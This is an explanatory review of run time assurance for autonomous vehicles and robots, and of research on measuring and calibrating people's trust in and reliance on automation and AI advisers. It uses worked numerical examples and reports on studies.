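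The sources disagree about which method produces jerky control. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and describe filters as smooth. Jäger and colleagues write that filters can cause rapid fluctuations near the edge of the safe set, which they count as a reason to prefer Simplex. Both can be right, since the car above lurches under a plain switching rule, and small fluctuations in the state can turn a filter's constraint on and off. Jäger and colleagues cite earlier work for their claim and did not compare the two methods themselves.

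Blending is a third option. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a weighted average of the two commands:

u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b, where λ = e^(−βh) inside the safe set

Far from the edge, λ is close to 0 and the primary controller has almost full control. At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, so the blend can keep the system in the safe set. The designer chooses β to set how early the backup starts to have an effect. Averaging two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the primary controller steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, the blend could send the car straight at the tree until the backup's share is large enough to turn it right.

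### What the guarantee assumes

Run time assurance guarantees that a system that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the primary controller proposes. This is a theorem about a mathematical model, and it applies to a real car only if several assumptions hold:

- **The car moves as the model predicts.** If worn tyres reduce its braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 45 metres it is already outside its real safe set, and even with immediate full braking it will hit the wall at about 6 m/s.
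- **The system acts on time.** At 20 m/s, a delay of a quarter of a second before braking uses up the whole 5 metres of spare distance.
- **The backup works when needed.** If a fault in the brakes disables the backup, detecting the danger correctly will not help.
- **The rules cover the important dangers.** Full braking protects the car from the wall but not from a lorry close behind it.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by up to 2 metres and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s. When they show 45 metres and 20 m/s, the car might really be 43 metres from the wall at 20.5 m/s, and would need 42.0 metres to stop. The spare distance that the monitor can count on falls from 5 metres to about 1. If the speed error could be as large as 1 m/s, the car might need 44.1 metres when it has only 43, and the monitor could no longer treat the state as safe.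 In general, with errors of up to e_d in distance and e_v in speed, the car must satisfy

d − e_d ≥ (v + e_v)²/10

where d and v are the readings. Larger errors therefore make the usable safe set smaller. Engineers treat wind, slopes and errors in the model in a similar way, by calculating every state the system might reach and requiring all of them to be safe.

A larger allowance for error causes more unnecessary interventions, and people may switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. The acceptable number depends on what the system is used for. Hobbs and colleagues point out that lift doors can be allowed to reopen unnecessarily because a passenger can nearly always take the stairs, whereas failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse.

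This approach works only for errors with a known limit. A sensor that misses an obstacle can be wrong by any amount. Engineers can add checks for signals that have stopped or have impossible values, but a plausible wrong reading will pass those checks. For example, a monitor that received the same filtered data as Ford's cruise control would have calculated plenty of spare distance and let the car continue towards the stopped vehicles.

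### Why the primary controller needs less verification

The proof that the braking car will not hit the wall does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. Developers could replace the controller with a neural network, or retrain that network every week, without redoing the proof. This is a large advantage for learned controllers, which engineers often cannot fully verify.

Most of the verification work then moves to the monitor, the backup and the switch, which are usually much simpler than the main controller. For vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend putting a verified safe controller beside the AI-based one instead of trying to make the AI model itself the trusted part. The backup doesn't always need to be verified.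 If the monitor checks every recovery path the backup suggests, the system can keep the last path that passed and follow it whenever the backup fails to find a new one.

The primary controller still has to be reasonably good. If it always commanded acceleration, the car would stop safely in front of the wall but be useless. A monitor that prevents collisions may allow other mistakes, such as moving into the wrong lane when that lane is empty. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports experiments with faulty high-level driving commands, in which protecting the vehicle's physical safety was not enough to keep it on its mission. The same was true when a neural network supplied the commands. Designers can add higher-level monitors, for example to check whether a route or task makes sense, but someone has to specify the criteria.

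Hobbs and colleagues advise against run time assurance when a simple controller that engineers can fully verify would do the job. They say it may be an unnecessary complication when failure would not be serious, because it adds cost, parts that can break and opportunities for attackers. It is also poorly suited to systems without a safe fallback. For example, stopping a car may be safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Some rules, such as how close a car may creep towards pedestrians, are too vague to define a safe set.

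Monitors can conflict. An aircraft might need to climb away from the ground and turn away from closed airspace at the same moment. One solution is to deal with the most urgent danger first and accept a possible breach of the airspace limit. Another is to combine the limits in one calculation, which can find a manoeuvre that satisfies both but takes more work to build. In Castrejon's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, Kerianne Hobbs calls combining such systems one of the biggest challenges in the field. The article also mentions two US test aircraft on which a human pilot is the fallback and takes over if experimental software leaves a restricted range of flight conditions.

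### Tests on real machines

Jäger and colleagues tested how far a guarantee carries over from a model to a real machine. They used a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it might have to on a pavement. A laptop took about 100 minutes per backup controller to calculate the states from which that controller could recover. In 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor checked one control cycle ahead, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path.

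With the same one-cycle check, the physical robot's maximum deviation from its path ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres across the tests. The simulation used the same simple equations of motion as the safety calculation, but the real robot did not follow them closely enough. Looking 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, ahead solved the problem, keeping the robot within 0.69 metres of its path in every test. With 10 cycles, the robot mostly stayed within the limit but reached 1.11 metres in one test that used two backup controllers in turn.

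The longer look-ahead came from experiments, not from the proof, so the evidence that it works on the real robot is statistical. The 15-cycle tests included 70 interventions and no violations. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 4% per intervention, by the same reasoning as for failure-free test hours. The researchers also used the monitor, with a 12-cycle look-ahead, on a controller that had learned to drive by imitation, and the robot's largest deviations were about 0.4 metres. The monitor took at most 4.13 milliseconds to decide, less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control cycle.

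Timing was tighter for the pendulum, where the complete exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. Calculating the safety index took less than a thousandth of a millisecond, and the monitor could switch to the backup if the network's answer was late. Nesti and colleagues ran the network under Linux and kept the monitor and backup in an isolated part of the same computer, so that a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side would not disable them. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the backup recovered it.

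The theory requires the monitor to predict the pendulum's next state, but to save time, their monitor checked only the current one. A single bad command could therefore have taken the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacted. This never happened in their experiments, probably because they had estimated the recoverable region cautiously. They sampled the region's edge in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the backup failed. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

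Singletary and colleagues tested their blending filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024, in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot acted as the primary controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The aircraft stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the closed airspace. It exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down slightly when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter started intervening earlier than necessary near the lower limit. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of technology, but the article reports these shortcomings openly.

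### Alarms for learned robot controllers

Engineers can calculate a safe set for the robot, the pendulum and the F-16 from their equations of motion. They have no comparable formula for the states that lead to failure when a robot uses camera images and a large neural network to tidy a kitchen. Developers therefore build monitors that detect signs of trouble, such as a long time without progress or inconsistency among several actions sampled from the network. These monitors raise an alarm but do not prove that a fallback can still rescue the task.

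*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates such monitors by estimating whether acting on an alarm does more good than harm. One monitor ranked failures well, but when its developers set it to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it gave them in 26.5%. Another, based on disagreement between sampled actions, gave false alarms in only 2.3% of cases, yet acting on its alarms was still estimated to do more harm than good.

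An alarm also has to come while the robot can still recover. In one of the evaluation's settings, each monitor raised the alarm too late in more than half of the episodes for which the researchers could compare the time of the alarm with the last point at which the robot could recover. This was partly because the chance to recover had passed early in many episodes. All 262 failures in the data were episodes in which the robot ran out of time after 220 steps, so a monitor could score well at detecting failures just by flagging episodes that had gone on for a long time.

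## Measuring trust and reliance

When engineers cannot build a monitor that guarantees a safe recovery, they depend on a person to judge when to let the system continue. Researchers study that judgement by asking people how much they trust a system, watching how they use it, or recording signals from their bodies. These methods often give conflicting results.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiological signals

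Questionnaires measure the trust people report. The widely used Checklist for Trust between People and Automation has 12 items about trust and distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7 after using a system. Other questionnaires measure people's general tendency to trust machines before they have tried a particular one. People fill in questionnaires before or after a task, so the answers cannot show how trust changes from moment to moment during it.

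A trust questionnaire can also measure something other than trust. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that the experiments did not fully incorporate the elements of trust, which include vulnerability. Participants who lose nothing by following bad advice may only be rating how clever the system seems.

Researchers record how often people hand a task to the machine, accept its prompts or override it, and how quickly they respond to alerts. These behavioural measures don't show why people acted as they did.

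Physiological signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone, but they are hard to interpret. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, point out that the physiological measures suitable for aviation all track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A driver's heart may race because she distrusts the car or because the traffic is heavy.

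Ranes and colleagues compared questionnaires with behaviour in an experiment with 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four simulated trials of about five minutes, managing four tasks at once, and could automate any of them at any time. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust machines also reported more trust after each trial, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation. They also did not use it significantly more when it was more reliable. Task type and workload mattered more. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to automate when they were busy.

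With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship, because a simple correlation in a group that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI adviser and how often they followed its recommendations, which means the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A relationship of that size could also exist among aviators without being statistically significant in the Army's results.

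*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review of driving research, cites an experiment in which Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between the trust drivers reported and how often they looked up to monitor the automation.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose two drivers each rate their trust in their car at 6 out of 7. One car gets through 99% of roadworks without help and the other gets through 60%. At least one driver's trust must be out of line with the car's ability, but the scores don't show whose. Knowing each car's reliability only partly solves this, because 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. A researcher can instead ask drivers to predict how many of the next 100 roadworks their car will handle, and compare the prediction with the car's record.

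The same gap makes it hard to interpret studies in which trust stays constant. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates* (Bhattacharyya and Carroll, 2022) summarises an experiment in which people searched for enemy targets with four simulated drones. At the lowest level of autonomy, the drones only helped to detect targets. At the highest, they classified and confirmed targets unless the person objected. Trust did not differ significantly between the levels, which would be good calibration only if the drones were equally dependable at every level.

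Predictions in the same units as the car's record make it possible to separate the first two of Lee and See's properties, calibration and resolution. In this invented example, two drivers predict how many of 100 roadworks their car will handle in each kind of weather:

| Weather | Car's record | Anna's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99 | 79 | 85 |
| Rain | 90 | 70 | 83 |
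| Snow | 60 | 40 | 81 |
| Average | 83 | 63 | 83 |

Anna has poor calibration because her predictions are 20 too low in all weathers, but her resolution is good because her trust falls by as much as the car's ability does. Ben's average prediction is exactly right, so he would appear perfectly calibrated in a study that measured only averages. But his resolution is poor, so he may take over needlessly on dry roads and rely on the car too much in snow. Anna needs to learn that the car is better than she thinks, and Ben needs to learn how much worse it performs in snow.

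Lee and See apply the third property, specificity, to moments in time as well as to separate functions. A driver whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts the lane-keeping less while low sun shines into the camera, and more again afterwards.

Researchers from the US Air Force and two contractors tested whether experienced fighter pilots trust each drone in a group separately (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Thirteen pilots each flew six missions with four drones in a cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, which Mator and Piper describe in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* as lagging behind in the formation before correcting itself. The pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before someone else told them about it. At the end of each mission, they chose one drone to strike a ground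 target.

The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. By contrast, Keller and Rice found in 2009 that errors by one automated aid reduced people's trust in reliable ones. The new study used a more realistic task and people who do such work for a living, which makes it more relevant to the Air Force. But 13 pilots is a small sample, the error was mild, and Joseph Lyons, who led the study, says the result needs replication.

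Judging each drone separately can also be a mistake. If four drones run the same software, a fault in one is evidence about the others, just as two programs written to one specification tend to fail on the same cases. In the simulator, however, the other drones were reliable, so the pilots were right to trust them. Trust also did not differ significantly when the researchers varied whether the drones were all of one type or of two types with different names and suggested abilities.

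### Two reliance rates

A person who agrees with a machine may have followed its advice or reached the same answer alone. To tell these apart, researchers usually ask people for an answer, show them the machine's advice, and then let them revise their answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

It allows researchers to calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as formulas:

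- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the machine was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the machine was wrong

Suppose a radiologist decides whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. On her own she classifies 70 correctly, and the machine classifies 80 correctly. She keeps her answer whenever it matches the machine's.

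| First answer and advice | Scans | Her correct final answers | Correct with perfect reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the radiologist right | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 90 |

Her relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She gets 80 answers right, which is more than she would alone but the same number as the machine alone. A colleague who accepted all the advice would also get 80, with rates of 100% and 0%. Perfect reliance gives only 90 because both available answers are wrong on the last ten scans.

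Simpler measures can be misleading. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines one such measure, the agreement fraction, as the share of final answers that match the machine's. The radiologist agrees with the machine on 92 scans, including the ten that both got wrong. With perfect reliance she would make ten more correct diagnoses, but her agreement would fall only slightly, to 90 scans.

Many studies measure over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with. By this method, the radiologist over-relies in 16 of 20 cases, or 80%. But she had already made the same mistake in ten of the 16 before she saw the advice, so the machine did not mislead her in those. Counting only the cases in which she started with the right answer gives 6 out of 10, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies ignored the person's first answer, ten used the two rates, and two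 looked at whether the machine's influence was helpful or harmful.

Splitting a study's results by whether the machine was right can change the conclusion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations did not make people measurably better at catching the AI's mistakes. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

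Estimating the two rates takes a lot of data. The radiologist's relative self-reliance comes from ten scans, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%. If she read only 20 scans, about two would count towards that rate. Researchers therefore have to pool many people's answers, which hides differences between individuals.

### Separating two kinds of loss

Perfect reliance, as the table defines it, would require the radiologist to know in advance who was right. She can only judge who is more likely to be right, and a sensible judgement that turns out wrong still counts as a failure under the two rates.

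Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also object that the usual definitions can lead to contradictions. If people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI, they would have done better by following the advice more often, which suggests under-reliance. Yet in several such experiments, most errors came from accepting wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance.

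Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers, and who always picks the answer with the higher expected score. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when the two answers differ. The radiologist follows the machine in 16 + 6 = 22 of 30 disagreements, so hers is 73%. The method then needs four scores:

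- R₀, the baseline, is the better of the human's score alone and the machine's score alone.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the best score an ideal decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the real person.
- B is the real person's score.

From these they calculate

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

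Suppose 18 of the radiologist's 30 disagreements with the machine concern sharp scans, of which the machine gets 16 right and she gets 2. The other 12 concern blurred scans, of which the machine gets 4 right and she gets 8. An ideal decision-maker would follow the machine on sharp scans and the radiologist on blurred ones, getting 24 of the 30 right. Adding the 60 scans that both got right gives an R of 84. The baseline R₀ is 80, the machine's own score.

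The ideal reliance level is 18 out of 30, or 60%, so the radiologist over-relies. Someone who had to follow the machine 22 times would score best by choosing all 18 sharp scans and four blurred ones. Following it on a blurred scan lowers the expected score by a third of a point, so Rₘ is about 82.7. The radiologist scored 80. Her reliance loss is 1.33/4, or 0.33, and her discrimination loss is 2.67/4, or 0.67. She would gain more from learning that the machine performs poorly on blurred scans than from a warning that she trusts it too much, because the warning would address only the smaller loss.

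Real cases rarely fall into such neat groups. When every scan or document is different, nobody can observe how often the machine is right about any one of them, so Guo and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound for the benchmark. For the lower bound they group similar cases, much as the example does with blurred scans. For the upper bound they treat the outcome of each case as knowable. In the example this gives a score of 90 again, with a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. The radiologist's main problem is the same under both bounds.

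Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

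In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. Such an experiment cannot show much about how well people combine their judgement with a machine's. Dividing by R − R₀ is also unreliable here, because a very small denominator can make minor differences look large.

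In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly larger discrimination loss. This also affects the two reliance rates, because they require a first answer, and asking for one may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

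The method covers only choices between the human's answer and the machine's, so it does not suit numerical estimates where people might settle on a value in between. Discrimination loss also cannot show whether people misjudged the machine or themselves.

### How trust changes with experience

Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured reliance separately for each decision and did not track how it changed over time. A Beta model is a simple way to describe such changes. It treats trust as an estimate of the chance that the system will succeed next time. The estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution, α/(α + β), where α is the running total of successes and β is the running total of failures.

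Before any experience, α and β are both 1, so the trust estimate is 0.5. Nine successes raise α to 10 and trust to 10/11, or 0.91. If a failure counted the same as a success, one failure would lower trust to 10/12, or 0.83. But people may react more strongly to failures. If a failure has a weight of 5, β rises from 1 to 6 and trust falls to 10/16, or 0.63. Returning to 0.91 would then take 50 successes in a row.

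Longer experience makes trust more stable. With α at 100 and β at 10, trust is also 0.91, but the same failure lowers it only to 100/115, or 0.87.

The weight also affects whether trust becomes calibrated. If successes and failures count equally, the estimate approaches the system's true success rate as experience accumulates. With a weight of 5 on failures, the estimate for a system that succeeds 90% of the time would settle at 0.9/(0.9 + 5 × 0.1), or about 0.64. People have good reason to be cautious when failures have serious consequences, but they can require a higher chance of success before relying on a system without underestimating how often it works.

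*Trust in automated vehicles* describes an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues in which fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control used it on the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. The Beta model produces a similar curve, with values of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83 over a run of successes.

The drivers had read about the system's limitations in the manual, but they tended to forget the ones they never encountered on the road. A single pair of totals cannot represent this effect. The review argues that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has encountered rather than by distance. The model can do this by keeping separate totals for each situation. After nine smooth motorway trips and no roadworks, a driver's trust would be 0.91 for motorways but still 0.50 for roadworks.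 A driver who applies the motorway figure to roadworks has low specificity, and may be looking at a phone when the alarm sounds.

The review also suggests that rare, unexpected events may affect trust more strongly and for longer than common ones, but it gives no figure, so the weight of 5 is only an illustration. Researchers would have to estimate the weight by measuring trust repeatedly, before and after failures. Bhattacharyya and Carroll describe a more detailed model by Lebiere and colleagues, which is based on a theory of how people learn from individual past experiences. In that model, the effect of a drop in reliability depends on what the person has experienced before.

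### Whether studies confuse trust with reliance

Benk and Sokol object that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how trustworthy a system is and record how often people follow it. They may then present the result as a finding about trust.

In their hotel review experiment, for example, Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's predictions. The AI was much better than people at spotting fake reviews, so anyone who wanted a good score had reason to accept its answers, even if they felt uneasy about it. Acceptance rates alone are weak evidence about trust because the relationship between trust and reliance varies. It was strong among Hergeth's drivers, moderate among people with an AI adviser and undetectable among the Army aviators.

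Reliance is often what matters in practice. If a radiologist follows a machine's wrong advice, the patient suffers the same harm whether the radiologist trusted the machine or was just in a hurry. Guo and colleagues' method does not measure trust, and researchers could relabel many older findings about trust as findings about reliance without losing anything useful. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies collected people's own ratings as well as their behaviour, although the ratings often concerned confidence or usefulness rather than trust.

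This reply justifies using the data, but not the claims about trust that some researchers drew from them. Those claims matter because people's behaviour may not reveal an attitude that will affect what they do later. For example, a pilot whose employer requires her to use the autopilot will rely on it whether or not she trusts it. Only a questionnaire or an interview would reveal that she plans to switch it off as soon as the rule changes.

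Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about ill-defined decisions to Guo and colleagues' method, which needs a known way to score the outcome. The two reliance rates also need a right answer for every case. A radiologist's scans have right answers, but for the hiker at the fork in the trail, a researcher would first have to decide whether the shorter path or the one with shelter was right.

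## Methods for correcting too much or too little trust

Anna underestimates her car in all weathers, so reassurance would improve her predictions. Ben expects the car to cope almost as well with snow as with dry roads. A general warning would make him more careful in snow, but he would also take over more often on dry roads, where the car hardly ever fails. He needs information that changes with the weather.

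Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on ways to correct trust and classified the methods along four lines:

- Some methods reach users before or after they work with the system, such as a training session, and others during use, such as a warning light.
- Static methods give every user the same information. Adaptive methods respond to signs that a particular user is relying too much or too little.
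- Performance information tells users how well the system does, and process information tells them how it reaches its answers.
- Warranted methods change trust by telling users what the system can do. Unwarranted ones, such as a human-like face or a famous brand, raise trust without making the system any more reliable.

The results were mixed, and the evidence has gaps. None of the studies took place in the field, and only two papers concerned medicine. Researchers most often checked whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, but people can pass that test and still trust both systems too much.

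### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the system's estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right. The radiologist might see "tumour, 95%" on a sharp scan and "tumour, 60%" on a blurred one, and follow the machine only on the sharp scan. This addresses her main problem of following the machine on the wrong cases.

The confidence display must be accurate. If a machine marks 100 answers with 90% confidence and only 70 are right, a user who would have got 80 right alone has good reason to follow the machine, and she ends up with 70. An accurate figure of 70% would have led her to keep her own answers. A display can also be accurate on average without helping the user tell which answers to reject, as when a machine is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70%.

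Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the cost of inaccurate displays. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three options. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence differed between three groups of 42 people:

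| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction reduced the benefit to people by around 40%. The misuse rate was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the accurate one. Only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI noticed the problem, and the three groups reported similar trust.

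In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the AI was over- or underconfident, and whether each of its answers had been right. About three quarters now recognised the inaccurate scores. Misuse of the overconfident AI fell, but people also lost trust in its answers and rejected more of the correct ones, so their overall results did not improve significantly. They seem to have taken the inaccurate scores as a reason to doubt the AI altogether, when the sensible response would have been to subtract about ten points from each score.

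Users also have to compare the AI's confidence with their own. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that showing an AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. People whose confidence in their own answers did not match their accuracy more often misjudged when to rely on the AI, even when its confidence matched its correctness.

### Language models that guess

Chatbots usually don't state their confidence as a percentage, but they can still signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the factual questions it does not answer correctly.

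The rate varied widely among leading models in the autumn of 2026. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon.

These figures are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all the answers it gave. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 40, giving about 24 wrong answers, so just over 70% of its answers are right. The other guesses on 4%, giving about two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. Both models answer the same number of questions correctly, but a user can safely accept a far larger share of the second model's answers.

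The rate can also change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon came out within weeks of Argon and guessed more often than Argon did. Someone who has learned from experience how far to trust a chatbot may therefore have to learn it again after an update.

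### Explanations

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, for example as a heat map over an image, a list of the factors that mattered most, or a few sentences. In theory, users will accept answers with good reasons and reject answers with bad ones, which would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. But an explanation is process information, so users have to work out whether the reasons make the answer likely to be right.

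Some studies suggest that people often fail to notice a system's mistakes even when they are given explanations or more information about it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even incorrect ones. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who received more information about a model became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because there was too much to take in.

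Other studies in the same survey found benefits. Visual explanations improved trust calibration in one experiment. In another, it helped to show people which factors had influenced a prediction and by how much, but the results for showing similar past cases were inconclusive.

Five studies with 731 participants in total, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, may reconcile these findings. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If a baggage scanner outlines a suspected knife, an inspector can quickly see whether it is one. A heat map over a mole shows which part of the image influenced the software, but a patient who doesn't know how to diagnose skin cancer still can't tell whether the diagnosis is right.

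Explanations can also raise people's scores without improving their judgement. Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the machine is right on 70. If an explanation makes the person accept an extra 10% of the machine's answers, right and wrong alike, she gains seven correct answers and loses three. Her score rises by four points, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. On harder questions, with the machine right on only 30 of the 100, the same explanation would lower her score by four points.

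The small overall gain from explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may have come from people accepting the AI's answers more often, since they did not become measurably better at catching its mistakes. The evidence supports explanations that make an answer quick to check. Other kinds are at least as likely to increase acceptance as to improve judgement.

### Stated limits

Before people use a system, developers can tell them where it is likely to fail. This should lead users to rely on it less in those conditions without relying on it less elsewhere. For example, the Mach-E's manual could have included a warning about approaching stopped vehicles at speeds above 65 mph.

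Knowing a system's limits does not always change how people use it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 study in which information about a system made people's confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested how stating an AI's limits affected trust among 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw the AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions, with a melanoma score, a reliability score for the assessment and a heat map for each image. Participants rated their trust in each assessment from 0 to 100, and the 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a bonus.

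The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no examples, a second saw two confident predictions, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer, even though the lesion was the same.

People who were warned about this weakness trusted the AI more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67. A warning would normally lower trust, but the warned group had also seen examples. The fairer comparison is with the fourth group, which saw the same mix of examples without the warning. Its average was about 71, and the difference from the warned group was not statistically significant. Confident and unconfident examples had similar effects.

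Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 images people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. But the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the match would have been closer for some sets than others even if everyone had always given the same trust rating. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so the 31% is weak evidence that people learned from the cases. Their calibration also did not improve over the 15 images.

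Telling people about a system's limits may work better when they can act on the information. Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study by Khastgir and colleagues in which drivers who knew what an automated vehicle could and could not do had fewer accidents with a less capable vehicle. Their trust rose in both that vehicle and a more capable one. A driver can take over when she recognises a situation that the car cannot handle, whereas someone looking at a skin image may be unable to judge whether a slight blur has changed the system's answer.

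### Practice with failures

Training lets people experience a system's failures before they rely on it in real use. For example, a driver might encounter snow, roadworks and a late alarm in a simulator. This should make trust more specific and help drivers remember the system's limitations, which they forget when they have only read about them.

de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, summarise experiments on people supervising four simulated drones with software that identified targets. Participants could check the drone's image before accepting its answer. In one experiment with about 160 people, half worked with four drones that were always right, and for the other half one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some participants in each half received information about the drones' performance.

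When one of the four drones was faulty, people with this information identified targets more accurately, and they checked the three perfect drones less often than the faulty one. But they checked the perfect drones more than informed people did when all four were perfect, so the faulty drone had reduced their trust in the others. Combining the information with practice scenarios produced the best checking rates and response times.

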